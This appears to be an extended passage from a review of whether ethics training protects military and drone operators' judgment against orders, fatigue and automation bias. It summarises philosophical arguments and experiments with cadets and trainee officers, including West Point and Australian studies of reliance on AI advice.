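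In an earlier book, Olsthoorn expected, as others did, that distance would make killing a little easier, but he now doubts that it generally does. He quotes Peter Lee, who has studied British Reaper crews, as saying that the crew of a Tornado jet flying low over the enemy may be more emotionally disengaged than a Reaper crew. Drone operators also do not fear for their lives, so they can put civilians first at no extra risk to themselves, and Olsthoorn thinks they may face less peer pressure than other troops. Emotional distance probably varies with the interface, and a ranked list of names seems more likely to create it than live video.

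### Whether operators notice the influence

Milgram's experiments are poor evidence that situations influence people without their noticing. Many of his participants felt the pressure, sweating, trembling and arguing with the experimenter, but went on anyway. However, people underestimate how strong such pressure will be. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted predicted that about one participant in a thousand would go to 450 volts.

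Automation bias and routinisation are better examples. An officer who accepts a wrong label does not feel pushed into it. After approving 40 targets in a day, an officer may not notice that they have stopped considering the moral question, and good values are little help to someone who sees nothing to apply them to.

A habit, however, can work even when the operator does not notice the situation's influence. Officers who always open the original video before approving a target will do so whether or not they feel rushed, provided they have the time. The situationist argument is therefore strong against lectures, oaths and appeals to honour, but much weaker against checklists and rehearsal with planted errors. It also gives no reason to doubt conduct standards that change the situation, such as a cap on the number of targets an officer may approve in an hour.

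Olsthoorn treats situationism as a reason to change the syllabus. He would teach drone operators about the pressures that make unethical conduct more likely, such as stress, lack of sleep, dehumanisation and the culture of their organisation. This proposal assumes that people who know about an influence can counteract it.

### Heller on idealised humans and debiasing

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubts that such knowledge helps. He mainly objects to how critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with people. He says the critics imagine an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls negative emotions and reliably turns thought into action.

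One of their favourite examples is a soldier who comes across children playing with realistic toy guns and understands from their frightened mother's face that they are no threat. Heller asks readers to suppose that the soldier is a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just lost a friend. Such a soldier may well misread the mother and shoot, despite having the ability to judge correctly.

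Heller thinks a person supervising an autonomous weapon faces nearly all the same limits, and may also trust the machine too much, trust it too little or lose concentration. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", and he expects autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do.

The obvious reply is to train people better. Heller quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wants money to go into finding out where and when soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and then into better ethical training, monitoring and accountability. Heller answers that it is almost impossible to debias soldiers' judgment to any meaningful degree, especially in combat. Debiasing means reducing systematic errors of judgment. He relies largely on reviews for the American and Canadian militaries and on research into emotion:

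| Technique | What Heller reports |
|---|---|
| Urging people to take more care | No appreciable effect on many common biases |
| Teaching people about their biases | Not consistently effective |
| Giving feedback on decisions | Unlikely to help much beyond a specific task |
| Considering the opposite of one's decision | Takes time that soldiers in combat may not have |
| Teaching statistical reasoning | Some success with simple tasks, few tests on complex ones |
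| Telling people they will be accountable | Some improvement, but bias remains |
| Suppressing emotion | Does not work and can make the emotion stronger |
| Changing how people meet the choice | The only promising technique against the effects of emotion |

Heller also cites an experiment in which naval air-defence officers assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. The experienced officers showed the same biases as novice trainees. This result is a good reason not to rely on experience to prevent bias, but it is weaker evidence against debiasing courses, because the experiment did not test one.

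"Almost impossible" also overstates the rest of the evidence. A technique that researchers have tried only on simple tasks may or may not work on complex ones, and a course that removes only some of the errors that pressure causes still offers some protection.

Heller dismisses the most promising technique because armies do not choose the context in which their soldiers fight. That is true of a patrol that walks into an ambush, but mostly false of a targeting cell, where the armed forces choose the screen layout, the number of staff and often the pace. His exhausted recruit is also a poor model for an officer at a desk, who is spared most of the fear, noise and heat but still faces overload and automation bias.

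Renic and Schwarz accept that people often behave badly in war, but they think Heller and other defenders of autonomous weapons take too narrow a view of how this happens. Soldiers commit some atrocities out of rage or fear, which machines do not feel. Calm people following a procedure commit others, and faster procedures could make those more likely. This is a fair objection to replacing people with machines, but it does not show that training would make someone who calmly follows a procedure more reflective.

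### Training as a cause of harm

Some critics think that military training damages moral judgment. Regina Surber (2023), in *Military Training and Revisionist Just War Theory’s Practicability Problem*, argues that armies have to discourage soldiers from reflecting on whether killing is right, because most people are strongly reluctant to kill. If her account of American training is right, recruits learn moral disengagement by firing at human-shaped targets until they shoot on sight, saying "engaging a target" when they mean killing, and being taught to act as members of a close group.

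Surber also cites 1996 figures from the Australian Defence Force Academy, where recruits spent 205 hours over three years on drill and ceremony, 44 on character development and 24 on military law. Hours are a poor measure of what recruits learned, and the figures are old.

The best-known statistic about training soldiers to kill is unreliable. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, reported that only about a fifth of riflemen fired their weapons in the Second World War. The military historian Roger Spiller later concluded that Marshall had probably invented the systematic data behind this figure. Surber repeats the claim that new training methods raised the share to 95% in Vietnam. Even good data would not isolate the effect of training, because the two wars differed in many other ways.

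Anyone who blames training for desensitising soldiers has to accept that training can change conduct under fire. A situationist can still argue that it does so only when it reinforces the pressures soldiers already face. Drill that makes soldiers shoot faster fits with their orders, their comrades' behaviour and their fear, whereas a lesson in refusing orders has to work against all three. Surber herself notes that soldiers must be ready both to kill and to refuse illegal orders.

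Following Aristotle, Vallor treats virtue as a settled habit of acting well for the right reasons. She argues that it requires moral skill, which people acquire like any other skill, through repeated practice, good models and correction. She worries that soldiers lose this practice when machines take over decisions about force, and calls the result moral deskilling.

Vallor thinks that keeping a human on the loop does not solve this problem. A person who supervises dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second to veto an attack is not practising moral judgment, and supervisors need to have made similar decisions themselves before they can tell when the machine is wrong. She would limit automation to tasks that people consistently do badly, and use AI to show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield or give them feedback on their decisions.

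One of the better replies to situationism is that virtue is a skill learned through practice. Skilled people often perform well under pressure, and the classic experiments did not test people with long practice in the conduct being tested. But this kind of skill takes long practice, and a few weeks of instruction followed by a job approving target lists would not produce it.

Sigurd Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks Vallor exaggerates the danger to individual operators. He objects that she treats military virtue as something people can learn only in war. If that were true, civilians could not judge their own armed forces, and most modern soldiers would see too little combat to acquire military virtue.

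Hugh Thompson was the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Vallor regards him as a model of military virtue, but Hovd points instead to a childhood that included scouting, the Episcopal church and a family that denounced racism. Nobody can tell from one biography which of these influences mattered. A situationist would add that Thompson saw the killing from the air and did not belong to the company that was doing it.

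Hovd attributes deskilling to changes in the institution. A basketball player can become less effective overnight because the league changes the rules. Similarly, drones made air strikes so cheap that the United States could carry out many more of them. Each strike might look as justified as before, while the campaign as a whole left civilians living under constant threat. A single operator is badly placed to see this, so Hovd expects deskilling among military leaders more than among operators. If so, even good training for operators would miss much of the problem.

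### Rules and virtues

Armed forces teach ethics through both rules and virtues, and situational pressure threatens them differently. Rules set out in advance what everyone must do, and following them depends little on a person's character. But Olsthoorn argues that rules are inflexible, often fail when there are no witnesses, and can stop people from seeing the moral side of their actions. Virtues are meant to guide people where no rule fits, but they depend on stable character, which situationists doubt exists.

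Olsthoorn thinks the traditional military virtues suit drone operators badly, because operators need little physical courage and loyalty to the unit can lead people to commit or conceal wrongdoing. He suggests moral courage, restraint and loyalty to professional ethics instead. His example is an acting sergeant on her first day supervising a Reaper crew. The others present thought an object on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a parcel, but she insisted, correctly, that it was a child. Her case shows that one person can hold out against a group, as some of Milgram's participants did against the experimenter, though not that training enabled her to do so.

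Olsthoorn recommends teaching rules, virtues and consequences together with the situational pressures. This is a sensible syllabus, but researchers studying such a course could not tell which part had worked unless they also tested the parts separately.

### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept that well-trained operators make fewer mistakes overall, so that finding would not decide between them. They disagree about these comparisons:

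| Comparison | If training protects judgment | If situations defeat training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained operators, with and without pressure | Pressure adds fewer errors among trained operators | Pressure adds about as many errors in both groups |
| Operators with strong and weak commitment to the rules | Strong commitment goes with better conduct under pressure | Commitment affects what operators say beforehand but hardly affects what they do |
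| Operators with and without a warning about situational influence | The warning helps them resist | The warning makes no difference |
| Familiar and unfamiliar pressures | Protection carries over to pressures that operators have not rehearsed | Any benefit disappears when the pressure is new |
| The same operators in different situations | The same people tend to judge well each time | Different people fail in different situations |
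| A new course and a new working arrangement | The course helps even if the screen and the deadline stay the same | Only a change to the screen, the deadline or the chain of command helps |

If Vallor is right that the work does harm, operators who have spent years approving a machine's choices will judge targets worse without the machine than colleagues who kept making such decisions themselves. If Surber is right that the training does harm, soldiers will be less likely to question orders to kill after basic training than before it.

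## Experiments on soldiers under orders, stress and fatigue

Testing whether training protects judgment requires comparing how much the same pressure changes trained and untrained people. Few experiments with soldiers do this. The closest ones study orders, and they mostly measure participants' sense of agency rather than the quality of their decisions. Other experiments put soldiers under stress or keep them awake for days, but have no untrained group.

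### Measuring the sense of agency

People tend to give flattering answers when a researcher asks how responsible they felt, so psychologists often use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay in milliseconds. People judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

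Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used the measure to study the effect of orders. They recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. On 60 trials, the agent chose freely whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, and earned an extra €0.05 for each one. On another 60, she followed the commander's orders. The true delay before the tone was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds in both conditions. On average, agents estimated it at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. They rated their own responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% under orders.

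Giving orders did not increase the commanders' sense of agency, although following them reduced the agents'. The commanders' estimates were almost the same when they gave orders (477 milliseconds) as when they only watched (475), yet they rated their responsibility for the orders at about 82%. Participants also chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29. If a targeting cell works the same way, neither the officer who gives an order nor the operator who carries it out may have a full sense of having acted.

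This measure does not test moral judgment directly. A difference of 50 milliseconds in an estimate may reflect how strongly people feel that an act is theirs, but someone can feel like a mere instrument and still refuse to do harm, or feel fully in charge and do it willingly.

### New cadets and civilian students

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment with soldiers. For their first study, they recruited 40 men who had just begun officer training at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and 40 male civilian students. After exclusions and withdrawals, they analysed data from 38 cadets and 39 civilians.

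Participants worked in pairs, one as the agent and the other as the victim, and swapped roles halfway through. The agent sat facing the victim and pressed one key to give a shock or another to give none. The shocks were real, at a level the victim had agreed was painful but bearable, and the agent could see the victim's hand twitch. When free to choose, the agent could earn €0.05 per shock. In the other condition, an experimenter stood beside the agent and gave an order on each of 60 trials. Half of the orders were to shock, and the agent still earned the money for each shock. Some participants took their orders from a uniformed army captain and others from a civilian scientist.

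People use a scale of milliseconds in different ways, so Caspar and her colleagues standardized each participant's estimates by subtracting his average and dividing by the spread of his estimates. A lower score indicates a stronger sense of agency. The civilians averaged −0.17 when free to choose and 0.11 under orders, so orders weakened their sense of agency. The cadets showed no significant difference between the two conditions. It made no difference whether the person giving the orders wore a uniform.

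Caspar and colleagues interpret their results as showing that orders did not reduce the cadets' sense of agency because it was already weak when they chose freely. In the free-choice condition, the cadets averaged −0.03, a significantly weaker sense of agency than the civilians had. Under orders, the two groups did not differ significantly. This interpretation is nearly the opposite of concluding that military life had protected the cadets' agency from orders.

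Comparing errors with and without time pressure can mislead in the same way. If a course made operators as careless with plenty of time as they used to be in a hurry, time pressure would add no errors, but the course would not have protected their judgment.

The scoring method makes even the pessimistic reading less certain, because subtracting each man's own average removes most of the information about whether his agency was generally strong or weak. A man who always felt fully in charge and one who always felt like a tool would both score near zero in both conditions. The scores are good evidence that orders changed the civilians more than the cadets, but much weaker evidence that the cadets had less agency to begin with.

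It is also doubtful that training caused the difference, because the cadets took part at the start of their programme, when they had received hardly any. They were also about three years younger than the civilians on average, and each group did the experiment at its own institution. Caspar and her colleagues checked whether a certain type of person joins the army. The cadets were less impulsive and scored higher on social dominance, but neither trait was linked to the effect of orders. How well suited to military life the civilians thought they were made no difference either. These checks make some personality-based explanations less likely, but they cannot show that a few weeks at an academy changed how the cadets experienced their actions.

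### Senior cadets and privates

The second study compared 28 new cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had trained as officers for about five years and had reached the rank of lieutenant. The privates had served for about as long, but their training had put less emphasis on accountability. All three groups took orders from a senior captain.

Besides the time estimates, Caspar and her colleagues recorded the brain's response to the tone that followed each key press. They measured the N1, a dip in electrical activity about a tenth of a second after a sound, and treated a larger dip as a sign that the brain was processing the action's outcome more fully. In the first study, orders reduced this response in both the cadets and the civilians.

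| Group in the second study | Effect of orders on sense of agency | Size of brain response when free (microvolts) | Size under orders (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cadets | No significant effect | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Senior cadets | Weakened it | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Privates | No significant effect | 7.8 | 6.9 |

Despite five years of officer training, the senior cadets had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. They averaged −0.13 when free and 0.09 under orders, much like the civilians in the first study. Their sense of agency was stronger than the privates' when they chose freely, but under orders no group differed significantly from any other. The researchers suggest that officer training restores agency, but if it does, the benefit appeared only when the cadets chose freely.

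The brain response suggests more protection. Orders reduced it by 2.6 microvolts in the new cadets and by only 0.2 in the senior cadets. Under orders, the senior cadets also had a larger response than either other group. This pattern is the most encouraging result in either study.

However, the test of whether orders affected the three groups differently just missed the usual threshold for significance, with a p-value a little under 0.06. The privates also showed no significant drop under orders, but their response was small in both conditions, which makes the result hard to interpret for the same reason as the new cadets' agency scores. The tone also sounded whether or not the victim received a shock. A strong response to it may mean that a soldier was registering the results of his action, but it does not show that he was paying attention to the victim's pain.

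Caspar and colleagues tested whether the senior cadets might have differed from the others before training, because cadets with a strong sense of agency stay in the army and the rest leave. They divided the new cadets from both studies into those who later left and those who stayed. Those who stayed had a weaker sense of agency and a weaker brain response than those who left, the opposite of what selection would produce.

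This check is useful evidence against one kind of selection, but it concerns only who left early in training, and other cadets may have dropped out later for different reasons. It also cannot explain the gap between senior cadets and privates, who entered the army by different routes. The senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate, and education can affect the brain response. The researchers think education is an unlikely explanation because new and senior cadets had similar responses when free to choose. That comparison helps, but it does not account for other differences between people who become officers and people who become privates.

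Caspar and her colleagues suggest that cadets first suppress their sense of agency to fit into the hierarchy and then recover it as they learn to command. They compared different men at different points in their careers rather than following the same men over time, and they call their conclusions about training tentative. They also could not test whether a strong sense of agency helps soldiers refuse an order, because hardly anyone disobeyed.

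### Cadets who could refuse

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets in their third and fourth years with 56 civilians from an earlier study that had used the same procedure and brain scanner. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies because participants thought that refusing would spoil the experiment. The researchers therefore made refusal easier by telling everyone that they could decide whether to follow the instructions.

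Each participant lay in the scanner, heard recorded orders that seemed to be live, and watched a video of the victim's hand. The victim was an actor posing as another participant. Participants believed that the shocks hurt, but the actor felt only a painless muscle twitch. Participants completed two runs of 120 trials, 80 of which came with an order to send a shock. One run used the tone to measure agency, and in the other participants sometimes rated the victim's pain.

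Every cadet refused to send a shock at least once. A smaller share of cadets than of civilians refused regularly:

| Refused to send a shock in at least 10% of trials | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Run measuring agency | 62% | 75% |
| Run with pain ratings | 66% | 71% |

With groups of this size, gaps of 13 and 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The conclusion that cadets disobeyed less is based on a comparison of average refusal rates (p = 0.04), which is fairly weak evidence of a modest difference.

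Payment may also explain part of the difference between cadets and civilians. Civilians kept the €0.05 they earned for each shock, but the army does not let cadets earn extra money during working hours, so their earnings went to charities they chose. Some cadets may have found it easier to justify a shock that raised money for a good cause.

The cadets were also less likely to disobey when ordered not to send a shock. Five civilians repeatedly sent shocks anyway, but no cadet did. If military training makes people follow instructions more closely, it will prevent some harm when the instructions are humane and allow some when they are not. To refuse unlawful orders and obey lawful ones, operators need to tell the two apart, and a general tendency to obey does not help them do that.

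The cadets' time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency than the civilians' when they disobeyed orders, but not when they obeyed. A second, Bayesian analysis of the same data did not support this difference. Cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more often. Agency may help people resist orders, but refusing could equally have strengthened the cadets' sense of agency.

Cadets who refused orders more often also reported more guilt and sadness about sending shocks, and these links were stronger than among the civilians. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that cadets need an emotional push to disobey, while for civilians moral reasons may be enough. A similar network of brain regions was active in both groups, but in the cadets refusal was more closely tied to activity in regions associated with emotion and with thinking about other people's minds. The researchers warn against inferring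 a particular thought or feeling from activity in these regions, because each has many functions.

If the emotional explanation is right, it matters for weapons operators, because a machine's ranked list is less likely to prompt guilt than live video. But the cadets reported their feelings after the task, and those who had often refused may have described them in a way that fitted what they had done.

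Refusing to give someone a brief shock is also very different from refusing a military order. The experimenter was a civilian scientist with no rank, and the cadets wore civilian clothes and had explicit permission to say no. An operator who refuses to fire may face punishment and the anger of colleagues. The operator may also be wrong about the target, a mistake the cadets could not make because everyone could see what each key did.

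Tricoche and her colleagues propose combining lessons on the law with exercises that show soldiers why disobedience is hard. This resembles Olsthoorn's proposal to teach drone operators about situational pressures. The experiment gives some reason to try the combined training, but no cadet received it, so its effect remains unknown.

### Nearness and anger in a field exercise

In *Performance of UN Military Observer Teams*, Canadian defence researchers Mandel, Vartanian and colleagues (2010) studied moral decisions in a more realistic setting by running an experiment during a course for officers and other personnel about to deploy as UN military observers. Observers normally work unarmed, so they have to protect people by negotiating. The 52 trainees were far more experienced than the Belgian cadets, and 77% had served for more than 15 years.

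The trainees worked in 19 teams of two or three. As each team walked towards its destination, a woman ran into the road screaming for help. An armed military policeman dragged her back to a clearing, where he forced her and a male civilian to dig what looked like their own graves. A sergeant told the team that the two were terrorists, that this was regular police business and that he was acting on orders. The civilians shouted that they were innocent and about to die. All of them were actors, and the trainees did not know which of the day's five exercises the researchers were studying.

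The researchers randomly assigned the teams to a near or a far condition. In the near condition, the woman escaped again after about five minutes, which brought her close to the team leader. Teams in this condition showed more commitment to saving the civilians and took more actions that might save them, but did not become more confrontational.

Long military experience therefore did not make these trainees immune to a victim's nearness. The researchers varied the distance at random, which makes this effect much more convincing than a difference found by comparing cadets with civilians. But they gave every team the same training and had no untrained group, so the experiment cannot show whether experienced soldiers are less sensitive to distance than other people. With only 19 teams, it also gives at best a rough estimate of the effect's size.

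Even in the far condition, the teams negotiated only 18 metres from the graves, much closer than a weapons operator would be, and could hear the civilians pleading. The result supports the worry that people make less effort for victims who are farther away, but the experiment did not test what happens when the victim is an image on a screen. The teams also had to decide how hard to try to rescue someone, which is different from deciding whether to fire.

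The civilians in the exercise survived only if the team kept negotiating until the end. They died if the team made little effort to intervene, or if it negotiated persistently but gave up when the danger to its members increased. Trainees who intervened and failed rated their own performance lower than trainees who failed after doing little.

This finding is a concern for ethical training, because a realistic exercise could leave trainees who tried to help feeling worse about themselves than those who mostly watched. If instructors do not discuss this afterwards, some trainees may learn that it is safer not to get involved.

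A second experiment on the course varied the mood of the militia leader the trainees had to deal with (Thomson, Adams and Waldherr, 2007, *The Impact of Emotion on Negotiation Behaviour During a Realistic Training Scenario*). A later review by researchers from the same Canadian programme, *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (Thompson, Granek and Vartanian, 2026), reports that trainees who faced an angry leader tried harder to calm the situation and were more compliant than those who faced a neutral one. They also reported more empathy but held more hostile attitudes towards the militia, and observers more often rated their behaviour as condescending, insulting or threatening.

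Anger changed the trainees' conduct in ways that are hard to judge as better or worse overall. Trying harder to calm an armed man is sensible, but insulting him could get someone killed. Compliance could be either a clever tactic or a sign of giving in. A single score for ethical performance would have hidden these differences.

Thompson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which civilians and military personnel imagined commanding a deployed force and had to decide whether to open its camp to civilians fleeing shellfire. About 80% of the military participants would have refused, compared with about half of the civilian participants. The military participants often justified refusing by citing the long-term needs of the deployment, not just the rules.

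Military experience may have changed what these participants considered the right decision, though the two groups could also have differed before anyone joined. Either way, the groups differed in their judgment rather than in their resistance to pressure.

Armed forces can also train people with staged abuses. *Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) describes Maple Guardian, a three-week exercise for Canadian troops bound for Afghanistan. During patrols or work with Afghan forces, troops might come across a woman being beaten or hear about sexual abuse or theft by local security forces. Controllers watched whether the troops responded and whether the report reached every level of command. If something went wrong, the controllers could repeat the event, add another one or stop the exercise to discuss it.

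Thompson and Jetly make a good case for including moral problems in rehearsals under stress, but they report no comparison between troops who had this practice and troops who did not. They also acknowledge that it could leave some soldiers more vulnerable, at least at first, by making them more aware of moral problems.

### Orders and moral reasoning without sleep

Fatigue is particularly relevant to weapons operators, who may work through the night even when they are in no danger. Several Norwegian experiments have studied it in cadets during or after exercises that left them almost no time to sleep.

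In Larsen's 2001 experiment, severely sleep-deprived cadets were ordered to fire. They expected to shoot at dummies, but there were living people in the target area. More than half of the cadets fired their weapons, which staff had secretly made safe.

The cadets' task was much closer to a weapons operator's work than pressing a key to give a mild shock, because they had weapons that appeared to be loaded and an order to use them. The experiment shows that officer training does not reliably stop exhausted people from firing on someone they should not. Because all the participants were cadets, we cannot tell whether training made them more or less likely to fire than equally exhausted civilians.

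The reasons for firing matter as much as the number who fired. Some cadets may have been too tired to notice that the figures were alive. Others may have noticed but trusted that their instructors would not let them kill anyone, a possibility that also complicates the interpretation of Milgram's results. Only those who thought they might kill someone and fired anyway showed a failure of willingness.

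Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, measured reasoning rather than action. They gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets five written moral dilemmas, once when rested and once after five days of sleeping only about two and a half hours a night. Some cadets took the rested test first and others the tired one, so practice should not explain any difference between the results.

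The main measure was the P-score, which reflects how much weight people give to moral principles, rather than existing rules or self-interest, when they reason about a dilemma. Lack of sleep lowered the cadets' scores. According to a summary by Sleep Education (2010), a blog about sleep research, scores fell most among cadets who had reasoned most from principle when rested and changed little among those with lower scores.

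The larger fall among high scorers could be a statistical effect, regression to the mean, rather than a sign that sophisticated moral reasoning is especially fragile. Some people score unusually high on a test partly by luck and tend to score lower the next time, while people with unusually low scores tend to rise. If lack of sleep had harmed everyone equally, the high scorers would still seem to lose the most, and the low scorers' expected improvement would hide part of their loss. The average fall is therefore better evidence of harm than the difference between the groups.

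A lower P-score is not always bad in a weapons operator. Tired cadets relied more on rules, and an exhausted officer who follows the law of armed conflict may do less harm than one who tries to work out the right answer from first principles. But this reasoning does not apply to the increase in self-serving judgments that the Norwegian researchers also reported.

Five nights with two and a half hours of sleep are also much harsher than an ordinary night shift. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found a similar change in moral reasoning during a milder schedule of night work, but P-scores fell considerably less. That finding is probably the better guide for a drone crew on regular night shifts. The Norwegian result is more relevant to staff in the first days of a war.

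Fatigue can also slow moral decisions. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, William Killgore and colleagues (2007) found that people who had not slept for more than two days took longer over dilemmas that involved harming someone directly. They were also more willing to judge difficult courses of action appropriate, though people with high emotional intelligence changed less. Killgore cautioned in a statement published by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the results did not show a decline in morality. But a tired operator with 20 seconds to approve a target may run out of time before reaching their usual answer.

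### Foreseeing moral problems in a simulator

A later Norwegian study used the planning of a military operation instead of written dilemmas. In *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013) tested 62 first-year naval cadets in linked ship simulators. The cadets completed one exercise when rested and another after five days with an average of two and a half hours of sleep. The order of the rested and sleep-deprived exercises varied, as did the two scenarios.

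After a briefing and 20 minutes of planning, each cadet had 10 minutes to list every tactical and moral problem that might arise. A typical moral problem was that the crew might lack the information to tell enemies from local people. Three experts, who did not know which cadets were tired, judged how likely and how serious each problem was.

| Average per cadet | Rested | Short of sleep |
|---|---|---|
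| Moral problems foreseen | 2.96 | 2.02 |
| Combined rating of moral problems | 12.50 | 8.02 |
| Tactical problems foreseen | 4.70 | 3.51 |
| Combined rating of tactical problems | 17.79 | 11.66 |

Tired cadets foresaw about a third fewer moral problems and a quarter fewer tactical ones. This is a failure of perception, because an officer who does not consider that civilians may be near a target has no reason to look for them.

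The average quality of the moral problems that the cadets did list fell from 5.15 to 4.48, but the change was not statistically significant. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training may explain the lack of a significant drop. The cadets may have practised thinking about the most obvious problems, such as how to limit civilian casualties, until these came to mind almost automatically. If so, training protected part of their judgment from fatigue.

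The experiment gives little support to this idea. A 13% drop is not trivial, and a larger group might have shown it to be real. People also tend to write down the most obvious problems first, with or without training, so a tired person's shorter list would still contain them. To show that drill made the difference, the researchers would have needed cadets who had practised some problems and not others, and then checked which ones they still listed when short of sleep.

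As in the other Norwegian experiments, the cadets did not have to deal with the problems in real combat. The researchers recorded what the cadets foresaw, not how they behaved once the exercise began. Even so, comparing the same cadets when rested and when tired gives good evidence that fatigue harmed their planning. They had the knowledge and training to foresee almost 50% more moral problems when rested than they did when tired. A rule that guaranteed them enough sleep would have let them use that knowledge and training.

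## Experiments on trained people who receive machine advice

Researchers can study automation bias without hurting anyone by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how often people follow them. The best designs also record what each person would have answered without the advice. The difference between that answer and the one they gave with the advice shows how much the advice harmed their judgment, and training protects judgment if it reduces this harm.

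Automation bias produces two types of error. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a clinic because the software lists it as a barracks. An error of omission is missing something because the machine missed it, as when an air-defence operator overlooks an aircraft because no alarm sounded.

### West Point cadets and the public

The most direct test with future officers is an experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took a short survey in which they had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, choosing only people 25 or younger who had attended university, to match the cadets.

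Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still undergoing testing. Whether the recommendation was right was random. There were nine conditions, including a control with no advice.

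The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to the AI's wrong answer. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
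| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Wrong advice turned fewer than half as many of the cadets' correct answers into wrong ones as it did in the comparison group. The experiment recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, so it measures the harm done by wrong advice as well as overall accuracy. It comes closer to measuring a protective effect than any of the experiments on orders or fatigue.

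Kahn and colleagues conclude that training and habituation can help military personnel use AI safely, though they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference between West Point cadets and the public. All cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI, but they also differed from the public in several other ways.

West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful observers before they arrived. The practice scores make this a serious possibility. The public got 52% right, barely better than guessing, despite unlimited time and feedback. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, so the volunteers may also have been more diligent than their classmates.

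The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. By 2025 many more people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, so a public sample from that year might have been more suspicious too. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because the aircraft task did not change and most people still know little about AI.

Once the researchers controlled for group, people's AI background made no significant difference to how much wrong advice they followed. This does not support the idea that the cadets did better because they had been taught about AI. But the index of AI background was rough, giving credit for things like having used a translation app, so the result cannot rule out a benefit from good teaching.

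The cadets may also have been more reluctant to change their minds. Ignoring all advice protects a person from bad advice but also prevents them from benefiting from good advice. However, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, which counts against this explanation. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets were therefore paying attention to the adviser's supposed reliability. This is a sensible habit, but it protects an officer only if the description is accurate, and in this experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right.

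Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, 44.4% against 45.1%. These figures are probably weak evidence about distrust of AI. They are based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which match the numbers of easier rounds with any AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Cadets who kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed therefore seem to count as rejecting its advice.

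Finally, a survey lacks most of the pressure of combat. Participants had only seconds to answer, but no superior was waiting and nobody would die if they answered wrong. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, whatever their score. Their advantage might disappear at the end of a night shift, or it might grow if military training helps most when the stakes are high.

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They found that people with the least experience of AI were somewhat distrustful of it, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and people with the most experience were better at judging when to trust it. If training affects people in the same way as experience, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the machine too much.

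### Shoot or do not shoot

A series of Australian experiments used a task much closer to a weapons operator's work. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports tests of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area carried weapons, so the gunners could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

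Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared and took out a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The participant either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run to the end. Some clips had labels that imitated vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen. The label was correct in a third of the clips, wrong in a third and absent in the rest.

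The labels did not significantly affect the decisions of the first 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and her colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about vision AI, and some of the hope that it will improve decisions, may be premature.

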